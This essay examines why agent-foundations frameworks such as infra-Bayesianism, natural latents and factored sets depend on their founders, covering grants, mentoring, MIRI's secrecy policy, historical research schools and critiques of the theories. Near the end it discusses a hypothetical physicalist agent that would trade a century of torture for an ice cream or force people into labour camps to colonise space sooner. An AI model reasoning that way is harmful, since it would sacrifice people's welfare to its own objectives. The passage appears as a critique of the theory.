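A field can fail to attract newcomers because it has too few open problems or because its founder solves them too quickly. The mathematician William Thurston described the second problem in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In the 1970s he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He rapidly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settled which spaces can have a foliation. Within a couple of years people began to leave the field. Mathematicians advised students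 against it, saying Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it.

Thurston thought that many interesting and approachable questions remained in the subject. He partly blamed his papers, which were written in a formidable style and assumed background that few people outside the small group around him shared. He had also assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they mostly wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to make a career.

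He behaved differently with his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. His geometrization conjecture held that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. Thurston proved it for a large class of spaces, but he put most of his effort into teaching his way of thinking through lectures, informal notes and conversation. He was slow to publish the full proof, and some mathematicians criticised him for it. A large community formed around the subject and found plenty to prove. Grigori Perelman proved the whole conjecture in 2002 and 2003.

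The founders in agent foundations have not proved enough to make others leave the field, but a newcomer may still fear that the founders will solve a problem first. Wentworth and Lorell worked on their conjecture nearly full time while offering outsiders $500 for it, and closed the bounty when they thought they had settled it. Lorell's later proof also resembles the foliation papers, but is more extreme. Anyone can confirm that it is correct, but Lorell declined to write it out in prose and had not studied closely how it works. When a reader asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, he said he had no idea and hoped a simpler proof would show why.

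## Grants, jobs and meeting places

Someone who has learned a framework and found a problem in it needs an income while working on that problem. In agent foundations this is usually a grant for six months or a year, and the people most likely to win one already have a framework of their own.

### A third researcher for CORAL

Kosoy pursues the learning-theoretic agenda in a small group called CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked donors on the funding website Manifund to pay for a third researcher to join her and Appel. She planned to find a suitable person, train them and write papers with them, and the money would have covered a salary, overheads and conference travel for about a year. She thought the project might fail if she found nobody suitable, hired someone who was not skilled enough, or chose an unproductive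 research direction. The appeal raised nothing, so the project failed before any of that could happen.

The appeal is undated, but Kosoy probably wrote it in 2025 or early 2026. It lists the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, among the past year's sources of money, and ARIA had closed its project with Kosoy by November 2025. Manifund had marked the appeal as unfunded by March 2026.

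CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their grants to Kosoy rather than to the group. Such grants fund a founder's work but don't create a post that somebody else could fill after her.

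ARIA's money came through ALTER, the non-profit that ran the $50,000 prize. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Kosoy's project as closed and most of the projects around it, many of them at universities, as still active. Kosoy's grant may simply have been short and reached its planned end. Either way, CORAL had to replace one of its five funding sources at about the time it was trying to grow.

The group has since found a third member, Vinayak Pathak, Kosoy's co-author on the 2026 bandit paper. Manifund's donors didn't fund him, so another funder probably did.

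### Grants to people and grants to groups

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its decisions in unusual detail. Its 2025 round distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators entered a curve for each applicant showing how much good they thought each extra dollar would do. Tallinn entered similar curves showing how much he trusted each evaluator. Software combined all the curves, and Tallinn made some final adjustments. The recommendations totaled $34.3 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts 89 recipients, an average of about $386,000 each.

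| Recipient | Kind of recipient | Recommended | Part conditional on matching donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | group of two | $140,000 | none |
| John Wentworth | individual | $258,000 | none |
| David Lorell | individual | $230,000 | none |
| James Payor | individual | $202,000 | none |
| Eisenstat Research Program | one researcher's programme | $593,000 | none |
| AFFINE (two projects) | network | $244,000 | none |
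| Timaeus | research group | $276,000 | $206,000 |
| MATS | mentoring programme | $289,000 | none |
| PIBBSS | fellowships and research | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |

In this round, two individuals, Wentworth and Lorell, each received more than the group CORAL, whose $140,000 would cover about four months of its spending. Some of the larger grants to groups were less certain. Tallinn would pay almost all of PIBBSS's grant and three-quarters of Timaeus's only if other donors gave too.

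The fund described each grant to a named individual as support for research led by that person. For natural latents, this meant $488,000 for the framework's two founders. A mathematician who wanted to spend a year extending natural latents could also have applied, but would have had to persuade evaluators that they deserved support as a research leader even though their plan built on someone else's ideas.

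Wentworth's earlier grants show how a founder earns this kind of trust. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report lists $35,000 for him to test a specific claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, and its *December 2021* report lists a further $50,000 for six months of general research. The fund manager had been consistently impressed by his work and thought him experienced enough for an open-ended grant. The fund passed the second grant to a private donor because general research might have included work outside its remit. By 2025 Wentworth's support was five times as large. His record made each new grant easier to justify, but would not help a stranger who wanted to work on the same theory.

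Finite factored sets have no visible funding of their own. MIRI paid the salaries of Garrabrant and most of his co-authors until it let the team go in 2024, and the 2025 table has no entry for him. The closest grant went to Sam Eisenstat, who co-authored the 2024 paper on factored space models, but it supports his own research programme. Half of that money went through MIRI as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations for people who have no charity of their own. Fiscal sponsors handle paperwork but have no students to send to the researchers. Ashgro sponsored CORAL, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity behind LessWrong, sponsored Wentworth and Lorell.

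Public grant databases omit some small grants. According to Asya Bergal's *April 2023* report for the Long-Term Future Fund, 52 grantees who asked for no public record of their grants received a total of $1.41 million, an average of about $27,000 each. Some of them may have been outsiders working on one of the four frameworks, since a newcomer without a track record could expect a small grant. Public databases therefore probably make the money look more concentrated on well-known founders than it is.

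Funding also depends on a few people's opinions. Three of the twelve evaluators, on a separate "Freedom" track, accounted for $1,002,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000, while the six on the main track recommended $12,000. The main track included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Soares had stopped expecting agent foundations to produce results soon enough, but the track still recommended $251,000 for Eisenstat and $108,000 for Wentworth. The table doesn't show how each evaluator judged them.

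CORAL's five funding sources are also not fully independent of one another. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million to fill a gap in its budget. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, most of it conditional on matching donations. If Tallinn or his evaluators lost interest in this kind of work, CORAL's funding from three of its five sources could fall.

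Timing adds to the uncertainty. For its 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of 22 April and expected to announce its recommendations in September. The fund can pay some applicants early through "speculation grants", which made up $200,000 of Wentworth's $258,000 in 2025. An applicant without such a grant whose money runs out in May has to find other work for the summer, and may well stay in it.

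### What a university post supplies

A one-year grant pays a researcher's salary, but a university post also brings lecture courses and new students every year, and its salary doesn't depend on what donors think of this year's research. Some students stay for a doctorate and spend several years on a problem the professor suggested, often with a stipend the department helped to find. Teaching a course gives the professor a reason to set out the theory in a sensible order. Former students go on to teach students of their own, so the theory no longer depends on one person's health or interests.

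In *The Chemist Breeders* (1972), the historian J. B. Morrell studied how far such conditions explain the success of a research school. He compared two ambitious chemistry professors: Thomas Thomson, who opened a teaching laboratory at Glasgow in 1818, and Justus Liebig, who opened one at Giessen, in Germany, in 1824. Both had research programmes too large for one person. Liebig's school became the leading one in chemistry, while Thomson's had virtually fallen apart by the late 1830s.

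Morrell gave much of the credit for Liebig's success to the glass apparatus he used to measure the carbon in a substance. Liebig burned the substance, passed the carbon dioxide through five bulbs of potassium hydroxide solution, which absorbed it, and then weighed the bulbs. He boasted that his laboratory had done 72 analyses in three months, while the Swedish chemist Berzelius had needed 18 months for about 21. By those figures Liebig's method was about twenty times as fast, and a student of ordinary ability could learn it. In one year in the 1840s, fifteen of his students published 32 papers in the journal he edited. Thomson never found a comparable technique, and Berzelius publicly attacked the results he published. Thomson also published most of his students' analyses in two books with himself as sole author.

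The two universities also spent their money differently. Glasgow gave Thomson a new laboratory in 1831 that cost about three times as much as the one Liebig got in 1839. But neither Glasgow nor the British government ever paid for Thomson's materials or an assistant, so every extra student cost him money. He lived mainly on lecture fees, and as his classes shrank his income fell from £587 in 1833–34 to about £200 six years later, when he had four students in the laboratory.

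Liebig paid about half of his laboratory's running costs for the first ten years. In 1835 the university began to pay his assistant, and from 1839 the state of Hesse covered the expenses of up to fifteen students. Up to that number, extra students cost Liebig nothing, and he could keep his fees very low. The number of students registered with him rose from about 20 in 1836 to about 65 in 1843. He won this support largely by turning down offers from Antwerp, St Petersburg and Vienna, and his salary quadrupled between 1833 and 1841.

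Kosoy's position is closer to Thomson's. Theorists don't need chemicals, but she has to raise a third researcher's salary before that person can start. Each recruit makes the founder's fundraising harder, whereas Liebig's students brought him fees and fame that helped him bargain for more funding.

Liebig's students also made his methods independent of him. Two of them, Will and Fresenius, wrote manuals on the Giessen laboratory's analytical methods. Liebig found academic posts for many of his best students, and in 1845 August Wilhelm Hofmann, a former assistant, took charge of a new college of chemistry in London and ran it on the Giessen model. Most of Thomson's pupils went into industry, and he sent several of the most promising to Liebig to finish their training. When Thomson died, one of Liebig's pupils took over his chair.

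This comparison can't show how much the money mattered by itself. Morrell admitted that his model tends to idealise Liebig's success, and the two schools also differed in technique, access to journals and the personality of their directors. Liebig's method seems to have come before the money. He was perfecting it in the 1820s, and his student numbers roughly doubled between 1830 and 1836, before the state took on most of the costs. The government's money then made a working school large and lasting. An agent-theory framework that gave ordinary students nothing to do would not gain a school just because its founder became a professor.

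Later historians have also questioned how much the school itself explains. Liebig's was the most successful school of its time, but only about a fifth of his students worked on problems in organic chemistry that he had set, and many of the others carried his ideas into industry and government. That fifth was still about 13 of 65 students, far more people than Kosoy has ever had working with her at once.

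Some historians give institutions a larger role. A proposed study of Liebig's school, described in a grant abstract on the research funding database Grantome, started from the premise that many promising specialties had died because nobody gave enough attention to building institutions for them. This is hard to test, because specialties that died early left few records, and some may have died because their ideas were poor.

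### Fellowships and the people who stayed

Mentoring programmes give people a few months of close contact with an experienced researcher, which is one part of a university education. Kosoy has mentored people through MATS and through her own track in the PIBBSS fellowship. Neither programme exists to supply agent foundations with staff, and most of their money goes to other kinds of work, so their budgets are weak evidence about any one framework. It is more useful to look at what happened to the people who learned a framework this way.

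Published sources show what happened to five people who engaged with infra-Bayesianism. David Matolcsi chose other work, and Jack Parker and Connall Garrod apparently moved on after making their videos. Gergely Szucs was still teaching the theory in 2025, and Pathak, who had asked about Kosoy's planned mentorship programme, is now at CORAL. Two of the five stayed, but the true share is probably lower because people who stay are easier to trace.

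Both of those who stayed worked with Kosoy or for ALTER. Their work benefits the theory but does not make it less dependent on her, because that work would be at risk if her funding ended. Even Szucs was missing from the team that Kosoy described on Manifund, perhaps because he worked for ALTER or had already left. Another project with the same initials, the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, collects donations specifically for researchers in learning-theoretic alignment, so at least some money is available to people who are not founders.

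The group Paul Rapoport mentored is a more promising case because its members did not depend on a founder. Their paper is recent, so it is too early to tell how many of them will write another.

When a fellowship ends after three or four months, a trainee who wants to continue can ask the founder for a job, which CORAL could rarely offer, or apply for a grant under their own name. Funders support research that the applicant leads, so a trainee who applies alone has a reason to present a new agenda. This may help explain why so many newcomers to alignment propose frameworks and so few extend one. That explanation is a guess, because nobody has compared the success rates of grant applications that propose a new agenda with those that extend an existing one.

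### Sending juniors to senior academics

A proposal called "Reverse MATS" would start from the universities instead. It came up on the Alignment Forum when Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and a researcher who posts as mattmacdermott discussed how they would use two capable full-time staff and $500,000 to strengthen agent foundations. That sum would have funded CORAL for about fifteen months.

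MacDermott suggested pairing two groups who seldom meet. Many junior people have read a great deal about alignment but have no mentor, and many experienced academics have useful expertise but know nothing about alignment. A junior person would work as a research assistant for an expert in, say, information theory or complexity science, and the two would look for a connection between the expert's field and alignment that might lead to a new research agenda. The junior person's reading would help because some problems that are common knowledge on the forums are easy to miss. For example, an AI system does not necessarily adopt its training signal as its goal, and a busy professor could build a whole research plan on the assumption that it does.

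Ammann liked the direction but doubted that the junior assistants were the essential part. She asked how senior academics would hear of the scheme and why they would join, and thought organisers would need workshops, conferences and personal networks instead of open applications. She had also seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency without connecting them to the risks from AI. MacDermott expected the scheme to work best with academics who already had some interest in alignment. Cold approaches would be much harder, he said, because nobody had written an introduction with arguments for basic research on agency that academics could use to justify a project.

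Gietelink Oldenziel thought that academics join the field when a problem looks tractable, interesting and open to the methods they have spent years learning, and that money does not persuade them. The large number of applications for the UK AI Security Institute's grants is some evidence against him, but the institute had also restated its problems for specialists, which fits his account. The conversation ended for lack of time, without a plan for carrying out the idea.

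The proposal might not bring new researchers to the four frameworks, a drawback that none of the three raised. An expert in information theory who becomes interested in alignment will probably keep using information theory. That would give the field more researchers and better ties to universities, but the newcomer would have no particular reason to adopt Kosoy's definitions or Garrabrant's. An assistant who already knew one of the frameworks could change that by showing the expert an open problem in it, so trained but unemployed learners of infra-Bayesianism are obvious candidates.

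### Conferences

The organisation Iliad runs conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, where people with different frameworks can meet. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a conference on "fundamental, mathematical research into agency", the third in a series. They planned to host about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March 2026.

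Such a meeting can pass on some of the tacit knowledge that founders leave out of their papers. It costs little compared with a salary, and holding it at a university makes it easier for mathematicians and philosophers there to drop in. But 35 people meeting for five days spend a total of 175 working days together, less than one researcher's year. The physicists who spread Feynman diagrams from Princeton had far longer together and had university posts to go to afterwards. After five days in Pittsburgh, a participant who had become interested in someone else's framework would still have had to find a grant to work on it.

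## What founders choose to do

One explanation for why frameworks depend on their founders is that founders would rather spend their time on their own research than on supervising trainees, writing textbooks or listing open problems. This can be a reasonable choice even for a founder who wants the framework to spread.

### An hour of research or an hour of training

As an invented example, suppose a founder spends 500 hours over one year training a newcomer, 40% of trainees stay, and each one who stays then does as much useful work a year as the founder could do in 500 hours. On average the founder gets back 0.4 × 500 = 200 hours a year, so it takes two and a half years after the training ends to recover the time spent. Counting the training year, the founder gets back only 200 hours if the research can matter for two more years, but 2,800 if it can matter for fifteen.

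The time left for alignment research depends on when AI will become so powerful that further research can no longer change the outcome. In 2025 Kosoy gave her forecast in *abramdemski's Shortform* (2020), Abram Demski's thread of short notes on the Alignment Forum. She thought that no method was likely to make much difference within two years, but that more than 15 years probably remained. That forecast is a reason to train people, which she has done.

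In 2021, Wentworth's median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI was 10 to 15 years. He planned to change strategy only when 18 to 24 months remained, which is about how long he thought he would need to assemble the best available solution. He thought even partial progress on understanding agency was worth far more until then than extra effort on anything else. His forecast also left time for training to pay off, but he put a high value on the research hours it would take from him.

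The return on a founder's training time also depends on how many newcomers can do the work. If 10% of trainees stay instead of 40%, the founder gets back 50 hours a year and needs ten years to recover the time spent on training. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with an unusual kind of mathematician, and had needed new staff to share its research taste very closely. He also suspected that some insights can't come until earlier ones have matured, in which case extra people would speed up the research less than their number suggests.

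This arithmetic leaves out the value of having a successor. A founder with a 5% chance each year of falling ill, running out of money or losing interest has about a 54% chance of stopping within 15 years. If the founder has trained someone, the work could continue, even if more slowly.

AI may also change the choice. Vladimir Nesov, replying to Demski in the same thread, argued that unfinished research is worth doing even if people would need decades to make it practical, because researchers could later direct capable AI systems to continue it. A founder who agrees has less reason to train people and more reason to write things down. Demski replied that this doesn't suit research meant to influence the next few years, when an almost-ready safer design would be much more useful than ideas for an AI to develop.

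### Garrabrant's succession of frameworks

Scott Garrabrant began posting about Cartesian frames in October 2020, and by June 2021 he was explaining on the AXRP podcast why he had moved on to finite factored sets.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of an agent who chooses whether to carry an umbrella while the environment determines whether it rains. The result is a two-by-two table of possible worlds. Anyone who writes down this table assumes that the agent could change its choice about the umbrella without changing the weather. This bothered Garrabrant, who wanted to derive that independence from something more basic. A factored set starts with the four worlds, and "is there an umbrella?" and "is it raining?" are its factors.

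He was also unhappy with treating as basic the function that turns a pair of choices into a world. In another version of the example, a meteor may strike before the agent is born. The table then has six cells but only five worlds, because both rows lead to the same world if the meteor strikes. Unlike the worlds, the cells are a product of two independent lists, so the relation between cells and worlds needs its own explanation.

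Garrabrant hoped to carry over much of the older theory, including its definition of a subagent. In the new version, a team member is a subagent if, once you know what the team does, learning the member's choices tells you nothing more about the world. This fits a member whose discussions affect the world only through the team's official output. But the condition is symmetric, so it still holds if you swap the member with the world, which makes little sense. Garrabrant admitted that factored sets had left him more confused about how to define an agent. In 2021, readers who wanted to work on subagents could therefore use either the older theory, which its founder considered inadequate, or the new one, which he had only sketched.

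The paper on Cartesian frames that Garrabrant and colleagues wrote for philosophers came out in September 2021, after Garrabrant had moved on to other work. Few people are known to have used the frames since.

On the podcast AXRP, Scott Garrabrant listed projects on his theory of finite factored sets that he did not expect to do himself. Somebody could restate the theory in category theory, extend it to infinite sets and look for applications in physics, or write a program that searches for examples in which the order of events can be inferred from data. He expected to work mainly on applications, though he thought he might also develop a version with symmetries.

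He also explained where the infinite case goes wrong. The theory relies on the smallest set of factors that settles a question. Take an endless string of 0s and 1s, with each position as a factor, and ask whether it contains finitely many 1s. You can ignore any finite number of positions and still settle the question from the rest, so there is no smallest set. A stranger can understand this obstacle and try to get around it. Appel and Mayer later worked on infinite sets, though the interview may not have prompted either of them.

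In late 2022 Garrabrant turned to geometric rationality, which replaces ordinary averages with geometric ones in the theory of choice. For example, a bet that triples your money on heads and leaves you with a fifth of it on tails multiplies your money by 1.6 on average. But the geometric average is the square root of 3 × 0.2, or about 0.77, so someone who repeats the bet many times will almost certainly end up poorer. The idea draws on John Kelly's rule for sizing bets and John Nash's theory of bargaining, both from the 1950s. Its uptake is hard to measure because many people already used this mathematics.

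Garrabrant came back to factored sets, the framework that gained the most co-authors, when he and five others wrote the 2024 paper on factored space models. His attention may have drawn people in, or he may have come back because the theory was the most promising of the three.

Another of Garrabrant's theories, logical induction, found someone to continue it. He was lead author on this 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved. By 2021 he thought it relied on a notion of time he didn't understand, and he wanted to "reinvent everything". Demski, who in Garrabrant's view took logical induction more seriously than anybody else, kept working in the area. The two were colleagues at MIRI, whereas someone interested in a theory usually doesn't have the same employer as its founder.

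When Filan asked what helped his research, Garrabrant named isolation. He had mostly thought alone for the past year, and said he had earlier made the mistake of averaging his opinions with those of the people around him. This is the clearest case any of the founders made for working alone, though he said it had been good for him that year and that he might want to go back to something else.

He also tried to make his work easier to follow. He held weekly office hours while posting Cartesian frames. He knew much of how to express factored sets in category theory, but he presented them with plain sets, partly to avoid adding prerequisites to a theory that had almost none.

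### Mentoring by Kosoy and Wentworth

Kosoy has repeatedly tried to recruit researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that founders don't want them. In the founding post on infra-Bayesianism, she and Appel told readers with the right mathematical skills that there was "a lot of shovel-ready work available". She advertised for a mathematician in April 2022, and the announcement of the ALTER prize that September also offered a fast track into research at ALTER. Since then she has mentored, lectured and tried to raise money for another researcher. These efforts have brought her a few colleagues, but it is not yet clear that any would continue the work without her.

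Wentworth has mentored in several rounds of MATS, where he has largely taught how to do research in a field without a paradigm, including how to choose a problem and test an idea on examples. Someone who learns this well may develop their own agenda and have no particular reason to work on natural latents.

Founders can therefore be generous with their time and still get few outside contributors. The evidence better fits a narrower explanation, that Kosoy and Wentworth have made time for people who came to work with them, but founders have been slower to finish things that would help people they never meet. The clearest example is Appel's textbook, which LessWrong's index still did not list in 2026.

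### Work kept private

Founders also decide what to publish. In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it expected a specific safety benefit from releasing them.

He gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and he thought its researchers would make progress faster if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas or defend them to a wide audience. They also worried that a better understanding of alignment might help people build dangerous AI sooner, and he used two comparisons to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, makes the answers more trustworthy but never makes the calculation faster, so publishing an idea like that would be safe. Probability theory doesn't tell anyone how to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering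 the methods that do.

Soares thought this worry was slowing people down even before they had anything to publish. Researchers avoided some lines of thought because they hadn't yet considered whether the results would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. A commenter on the forum copy of the announcement, *On MIRI's new research directions*, found the case for focus convincing and compared it to advice that start-up founders do two or three things each day and ignore the rest.

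Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get outside criticism and raise money, and other people would benefit less from its ideas. He planned to offset only the damage to recruitment. He thought outsiders were not missing much, because ideas spread quickly once they are clear. For example, the physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism, and most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

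The comparison also supports the opposite policy of publishing ideas before they are clear. Maxwell could build on Faraday's research because Faraday had published it and Maxwell had read it closely. If Faraday had kept his notes in his laboratory until they were clear, he would have needed an assistant as able as Maxwell to do the same work.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought MIRI's decision to go silent was useful, if only because it would show other organisations what happens. In its review of the year, MIRI reported three new research staff since late 2017, including the well-known programmer Edward Kmett, and expected that number to reach six to eight by the end of 2019, against an earlier goal of ten. Two years after the announcement, Soares judged that the new research had largely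 failed. Outsiders can learn little from this failure because MIRI published few of the technical details.

The policy doesn't directly explain why so few people work on Cartesian frames or factored sets, since Garrabrant published both while it was in force, though it may have had an indirect effect. Soares also encouraged researchers who did publish to treat explanation as secondary and to worry less about wide appeal. For frameworks that only a few people understood, that advice probably mattered more than the secrecy.

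Kosoy publishes her theorems but keeps some ideas about applying them private. In his thread, Demski suggested scaling up infra-Bayesianism as one way to give AI companies a safer technology to switch to. Cole Wyeth, another researcher, guessed that a version able to compete with today's language models would keep little of the mathematics, and would probably be a change in how developers train those models that makes them more cautious when uncertain.

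Kosoy replied that she didn't see safer language-model agents as a workable route to alignment, and that researchers should develop the theory of agents first. She didn't want to speculate in public about rough practical versions of infra-Bayesianism because the subject seemed "exfohazardous", meaning that the information could do harm if it spread beyond the people who have it. Wyeth accepted this but said it meant the conversation couldn't make real progress there.

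Kosoy's reason for holding back results is similar to MIRI's. A learner that copes well with a world it can't fully model might be more capable as well as safer, and nobody can take back a published method. Holding results back hinders people who want to build systems, who are also the people most likely to come from outside agent theory. Aryal and colleagues built their agent in 2026 anyway. If Kosoy already knew what would and wouldn't work at a larger scale, groups like theirs may spend months rediscovering it. Soares had listed such duplicated work among the drawbacks of releasing results late.

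When a reader asked whether a better understanding of abstraction might help people build unaligned AI, Wentworth said he was concerned enough to have considered keeping his work secret. He decided against it because he thought publishing was clearly better than the current situation, in which developers build systems out of huge lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. He could imagine changing his mind if AI progress stalled for years.

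### Fields after a leading scientist dies

A founder may also discourage newcomers without meaning to, by being the obvious authority. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), which studied 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active.

Azoulay and colleagues defined each researcher's subfields with a PubMed algorithm that finds articles on similar topics from their keywords, titles and abstracts. The algorithm doesn't use citations or collaborations, so a subfield could include people the researcher had never met. This produced 3,076 subfields in which a leading scientist had died. For comparison, they used 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched the two groups through papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers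 of authors and citations and leading scientists of similar age. They then compared changes in publication between the groups, leaving out the leading scientists' own papers.

After a scientist's death, papers by their past co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and within five years this increase fully offset the fall. The increase was larger, about 38%, among papers that later ranked in the most-cited 1% of their year. Most of the researchers behind the growth had done little or no work in the subfield before, and most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the dead scientist.

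The scientists apparently had not blocked anyone directly. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and three others had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging a famous figure was enough to deter outsiders. The increase was about 13% where the scientist had more citations than the median and under 4% where they had fewer. Outsiders also seemed to enter less readily where the remaining researchers formed a close group with shared methods, but these differences were not statistically significant.

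Azoulay and colleagues' results don't imply that agent-theory frameworks would grow if their founders left. They warned against applying the results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, and their figures show why. Past co-authors wrote only about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield, so a small percentage rise in everyone else's output outweighed a large percentage fall in theirs. If co-authors had written 90% of the papers, the same percentage changes would have reduced the total by almost 18%. The study also left out founders' own papers, which make up most of the theoretical work on infra-Bayesianism and natural latents and would stop if the founders left.

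The study also measured activity on a topic, while founder dependence concerns a particular set of definitions. The newcomers in the life sciences kept to the subfield's main topics but mostly drew on ideas from elsewhere. If the same happened in agent foundations, more people might study how agents learn or share concepts, but without using sa-measures or natural latents. That could be good for alignment, but the frameworks would still be abandoned.

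Of the four frameworks, Cartesian frames came closest to losing its founder when Garrabrant moved away from it, though he was still around to answer questions. He had said publicly that he was working on something else, so outsiders had little reason to fear competing with him, but very few took up the theory.

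## Whether the frameworks are useful enough to adopt

Hard notation and short grants can keep people away from a good theory, but people may also stay away because they studied the theory and correctly decided that it wasn't worth more of their time. If so, the theory's dependence on its founders doesn't need fixing, because the founders are continuing work that other able people think unpromising.

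The best evidence for this view comes from critics who did not face the usual difficulties. Matolcsi had mathematical training and Kosoy's help. Nate Soares, who had long wanted a theory like Wentworth's, questioned him about it during a journey of about 36 hours and remained unimpressed by the mathematics. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of the same work, after writing formal proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched. Lang later co-authored the 2024 paper on factored space models, so he was willing to work on somebody else's framework.

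### What infra-Bayesianism had proved by 2023

Matolcsi compared infra-Bayesianism with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the best expected result. No computer could run it, and it would learn extremely slowly. It also handles traps, actions that do irreversible harm, badly. If its starting beliefs make every action except one seem fatal, it repeats the safe action forever and never finds out whether those beliefs were right. With different starting beliefs, it may try something fatal at once. Its hypotheses also leave out any world that contains AIXI itself, which is the problem Kosoy and Appel set out to solve.

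Matolcsi thought infra-Bayesianism improved on classical learning theory here, but couldn't tell by how much. The theory did not address AIXI's slow learning, and Kosoy's ideas about traps were still unexplored. The openings of the founding posts had led him to expect answers to much of the problem. He found many definitions and some conjectures, but hardly any proofs that infra-Bayesian agents had useful properties that couldn't also be proved for AIXI.

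He also doubted the theory's main attraction, that a hypothesis need only describe part of the world. He suspected that these partial hypotheses would also have to be impossibly detailed for an agent to do well. By his account, Kosoy would answer that ordinary Bayesianism isn't really an option either, because it needs complete hypotheses. That is a good reason to look for a replacement, but it doesn't show that infra-Bayesianism is the right one.

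Later work is a better reply. Foster and colleagues had developed a theory that gives nearly exact bounds on regret for all reasonable learning problems in a broad class. In their 2025 paper, Appel and Kosoy extended it to infra-Bayesian hypotheses, though Kosoy said their bounds were not quite as tight. Their algorithm forms its beliefs much as Garrabrant's logical induction does, which is an unexpected link between two separate theories. Matolcsi had found almost nothing of this kind in 2023. But the result applies only to learners that get many tries, so it doesn't help with traps.

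### Napoleon and the ideal agent

Matolcsi would probably have doubted the theory's usefulness even if it had produced more theorems. He explained the hope behind it with an analogy to chess. Nobody can learn much from inspecting AlphaZero's neural network or Garry Kasparov's brain, but both play roughly like minimax, the rule of choosing the move that is best against perfect replies. Minimax never loses to the scholar's mate, a quick checkmate, so we can guess that AlphaZero and Kasparov won't either. If a powerful AI were similarly close to some ideal agent, theorems about that agent would help people predict the AI's behavior.

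Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI to be nowhere near an ideal. He imagined it as about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller together, with an immense capacity to copy itself. Napoleon pursued some goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. But Matolcsi didn't think knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian reasoning would have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements, or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful.

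Kosoy agrees that real systems will at best approximate the theory, but expects it to give useful insights into them. She conjectures that all sufficiently advanced minds approach a single type, and her best guess at that type is infra-Bayesian physicalism. She also hopes that people will build AI on principles they understand, or learn how deep learning approximates an ideal. She has written that a pretty good theory of deep learning will more likely than not exist within a decade, but Matolcsi expects powerful AI to arrive first.

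The chess example gives each view some support. Beginners fall for the scholar's mate, so minimax predicts strong players better than weak ones. A model of an ideal agent would be a poor guide if the decisive events involve an AI at Napoleon's level, and a better one if people still have choices to make about systems far beyond that level.

### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi's most serious objection is to physicalism. A physicalist agent cares about which computations the universe runs, but under the framework's mathematics it cannot value any computation below zero. This constraint, called the monotonicity principle, means that suffering can never count as worse than nothing. Such an agent would agree to a person being created and tortured for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream.

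Matolcsi argued that standard infra-Bayesianism reaches the same conclusion if one accepts a common moral intuition, that when identical copies of a person suffer, the badness grows more slowly than the number of copies. Suppose it grows with the square root of that number. An agent that plans for the worst assumes that the unobserved parts of the universe are full of suffering, including, say, a trillion copies of this torture. One more copy then adds only about 0.0000005 of the badness of a single torture without copies. In the same worst case, nobody else is enjoying this ice cream, so it counts in full. If badness instead grew in proportion to the number of copies, the agent would refuse the trade, but physicalism relies on counting identical copies only once.

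Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent thinks anything could be running somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent refines its picture of the world, and she doesn't yet know whether it is necessary. She has also suggested that in a finite universe torture would take up room that could hold happiness, so the agent would create little suffering. Matolcsi answered that such an agent would still put the Earth's population into labour camps if that helped it colonise space a little sooner.

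She sees these assumptions as directions for research and has never proposed building an AI on them now. But in a review of her own post on physicalism, she called this the strongest objection to it and wrote that "every solution I know requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". In 2023, Matolcsi hoped that someone would write a follow-up in a year or two and asked whether there would be a version without the principle by then. Marcus Ogren attempted one in 2025 with his non-monotonic version.

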